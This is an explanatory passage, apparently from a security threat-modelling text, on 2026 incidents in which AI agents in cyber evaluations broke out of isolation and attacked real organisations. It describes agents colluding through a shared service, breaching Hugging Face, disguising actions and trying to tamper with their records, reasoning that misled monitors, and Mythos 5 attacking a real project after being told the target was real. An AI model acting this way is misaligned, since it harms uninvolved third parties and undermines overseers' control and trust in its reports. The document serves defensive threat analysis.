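The incidents of 2026 let us compare what developers assumed about their agents with what the agents did. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on isolation to keep the tests safe. Between the 11th and 13th, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

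OpenAI's technical report appeared on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), done for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, appeared the same day. Together, the two accounts show four things that the safety of the tests depended on.

| What safety depended on | What happened | Could a design review have listed it? |
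|---|---|---|
| Agents work separately | About 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared software service | Yes, because a diagram would show them all connected to the same service |
| Agents reach the internet only through approved channels | Unknown flaws in the shared service opened another way out | The route, yes, but not the particular flaws |
| Agents have a permitted way to finish their task | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Not from a diagram, but past results would show it |
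| Staff recognise a breach and stop it | Staff saw signs from May onwards, but testing continued | Yes, if the review covered the people who respond to alerts |

An analyst using STRIDE would have raised the first threat, because the shared service stored data for many agents and one agent might leave something there for another to read. In May the agents passed notes this way, using shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for the service and without exploiting any flaw. A reviewer who assumed the agents were honest might still have dismissed the threat, since independent programs have no obvious reason to write to each other.

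The flaws in the service were previously unknown, and no diagram could have identified them. But under elevation of privilege, an analyst could have written "an agent takes over the shared service" and seen that the service had a path to the outside. By the test used earlier, that entry would have been worthwhile if it had led the company to add a second, independent barrier. OpenAI now designs its research systems this way, assuming that any one part may fail.

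By July, OpenAI staff had already seen evidence of the threat. Around 26 May, a team observed both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the shared service to communicate, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders took the service offline after finding that agents had taken control of it. Testing resumed two days later with some of the weaknesses fixed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the communication between agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. A threat model would have helped only if somebody had updated it with what the staff had seen.

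The scale of the cooperation was harder to foresee. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found that some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the others. An attack tree that weighs each step by what the individual attacker could lose would have badly misjudged them. One of the investigators later wrote a post called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. OpenAI concluded that agents can combine weaknesses into attacks that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately", which is how STRIDE-per-element is designed to assess them.

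Even afterwards, the two accounts disagree about the agents' goal. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check. An analyst who put "steal the answers" at the root of an attack tree might therefore have chosen the wrong goal. Starting from "agents reach outside systems" would have avoided the need to know the goal.

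The agents' records are another weak point. Wijk and colleagues report that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agent disguised an action, always on a small scale. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, though they say these agents were often unreliable. The 7% figure is therefore approximate, but it is reason enough not to treat an agent's transcript as an audit log unless something outside the agent's control records it.

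### Anthropic's open connection

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines, set up by an outside partner, had an open connection. Anthropic and the partner had each misunderstood what the other had arranged, so in this case there was no barrier for the models to defeat.

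A diagram based on what the two companies believed would have had no arrow to the internet, so STRIDE would not have covered that connection. The written list of assumptions would have worked better, because somebody can test an assumption such as "The test machines cannot reach the internet" before the first run. Anthropic acknowledges that careful checks of every internet path would have helped to reveal the problem. The refund desk had the same kind of problem when its operations team moved the audit log without telling the analyst.

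The connection stayed open for months. US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter that the earliest known incident, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident from January that the first search had missed, so the delay was longer than the letter said.

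In its September assessment, Anthropic also revised its account of the models' behaviour. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, as the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When researchers reran parts of that episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions unless the evidence was unambiguous.

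An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Other safeguards, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have stopped that incident.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Newer models may be more capable of an attack but less inclined to attempt it, so an analyst should estimate capability and inclination separately. The analyst should also treat the 30% figure with caution, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, and this time they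 were right.

The company had not anticipated the incidents in its pre-release tests, none of which had combined conflicting signs about whether the exercise was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Impossible tasks had contributed to the attack on Hugging Face too, so future lists should include "the agent can't finish its task by permitted means". At the refund desk, this could happen if the agent had to settle every claim within an hour while the purchase records were offline.

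Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model then tried to get malicious code into a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that it continued even when told that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test. Safety depended on the model staying within the exercise, and a review that treated the model as a possible attacker would have questioned that assumption first.

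### Can analysts list the moves of an abler adversary?

The case for making such lists is that developers have to decide how to contain a system before they know what it will do. They can't wait for a catastrophe to learn from it, and the record of lesser incidents has only begun to form. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those cases can supply new entries for a checklist, but they involve only models that already exist.

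The case against relying on these methods is that a more capable adversary is more likely to exploit whatever the analysts miss. Suppose a system has 20 possible routes of attack, and the analysts have an independent 90% chance of finding and blocking each one. They have a 73% chance (0.9³) of stopping a casual thief who tries three routes and gives up, but only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of stopping a persistent agent that tries all 20. A superintelligence might also find routes that the analysts could not have recognised as routes.

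The 2026 incidents support parts of both arguments. The agents found new flaws and cooperated in ways that surprised an investigator, but several of the omissions were simple. Nobody had confirmed that the test machines were offline, and hundreds of agents shared a service that could reach the outside. Competent reviewers could have listed both problems even if they couldn't outthink the models.

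That is a reason to do the reviews, but the next omission may be harder to find. Investigators could reconstruct these incidents because the agents left tens of thousands of messages and usually described their plans in their reasoning. They might never have noticed an agent that hid its actions better, so the known cases probably make AI adversaries look easier to anticipate than they are.
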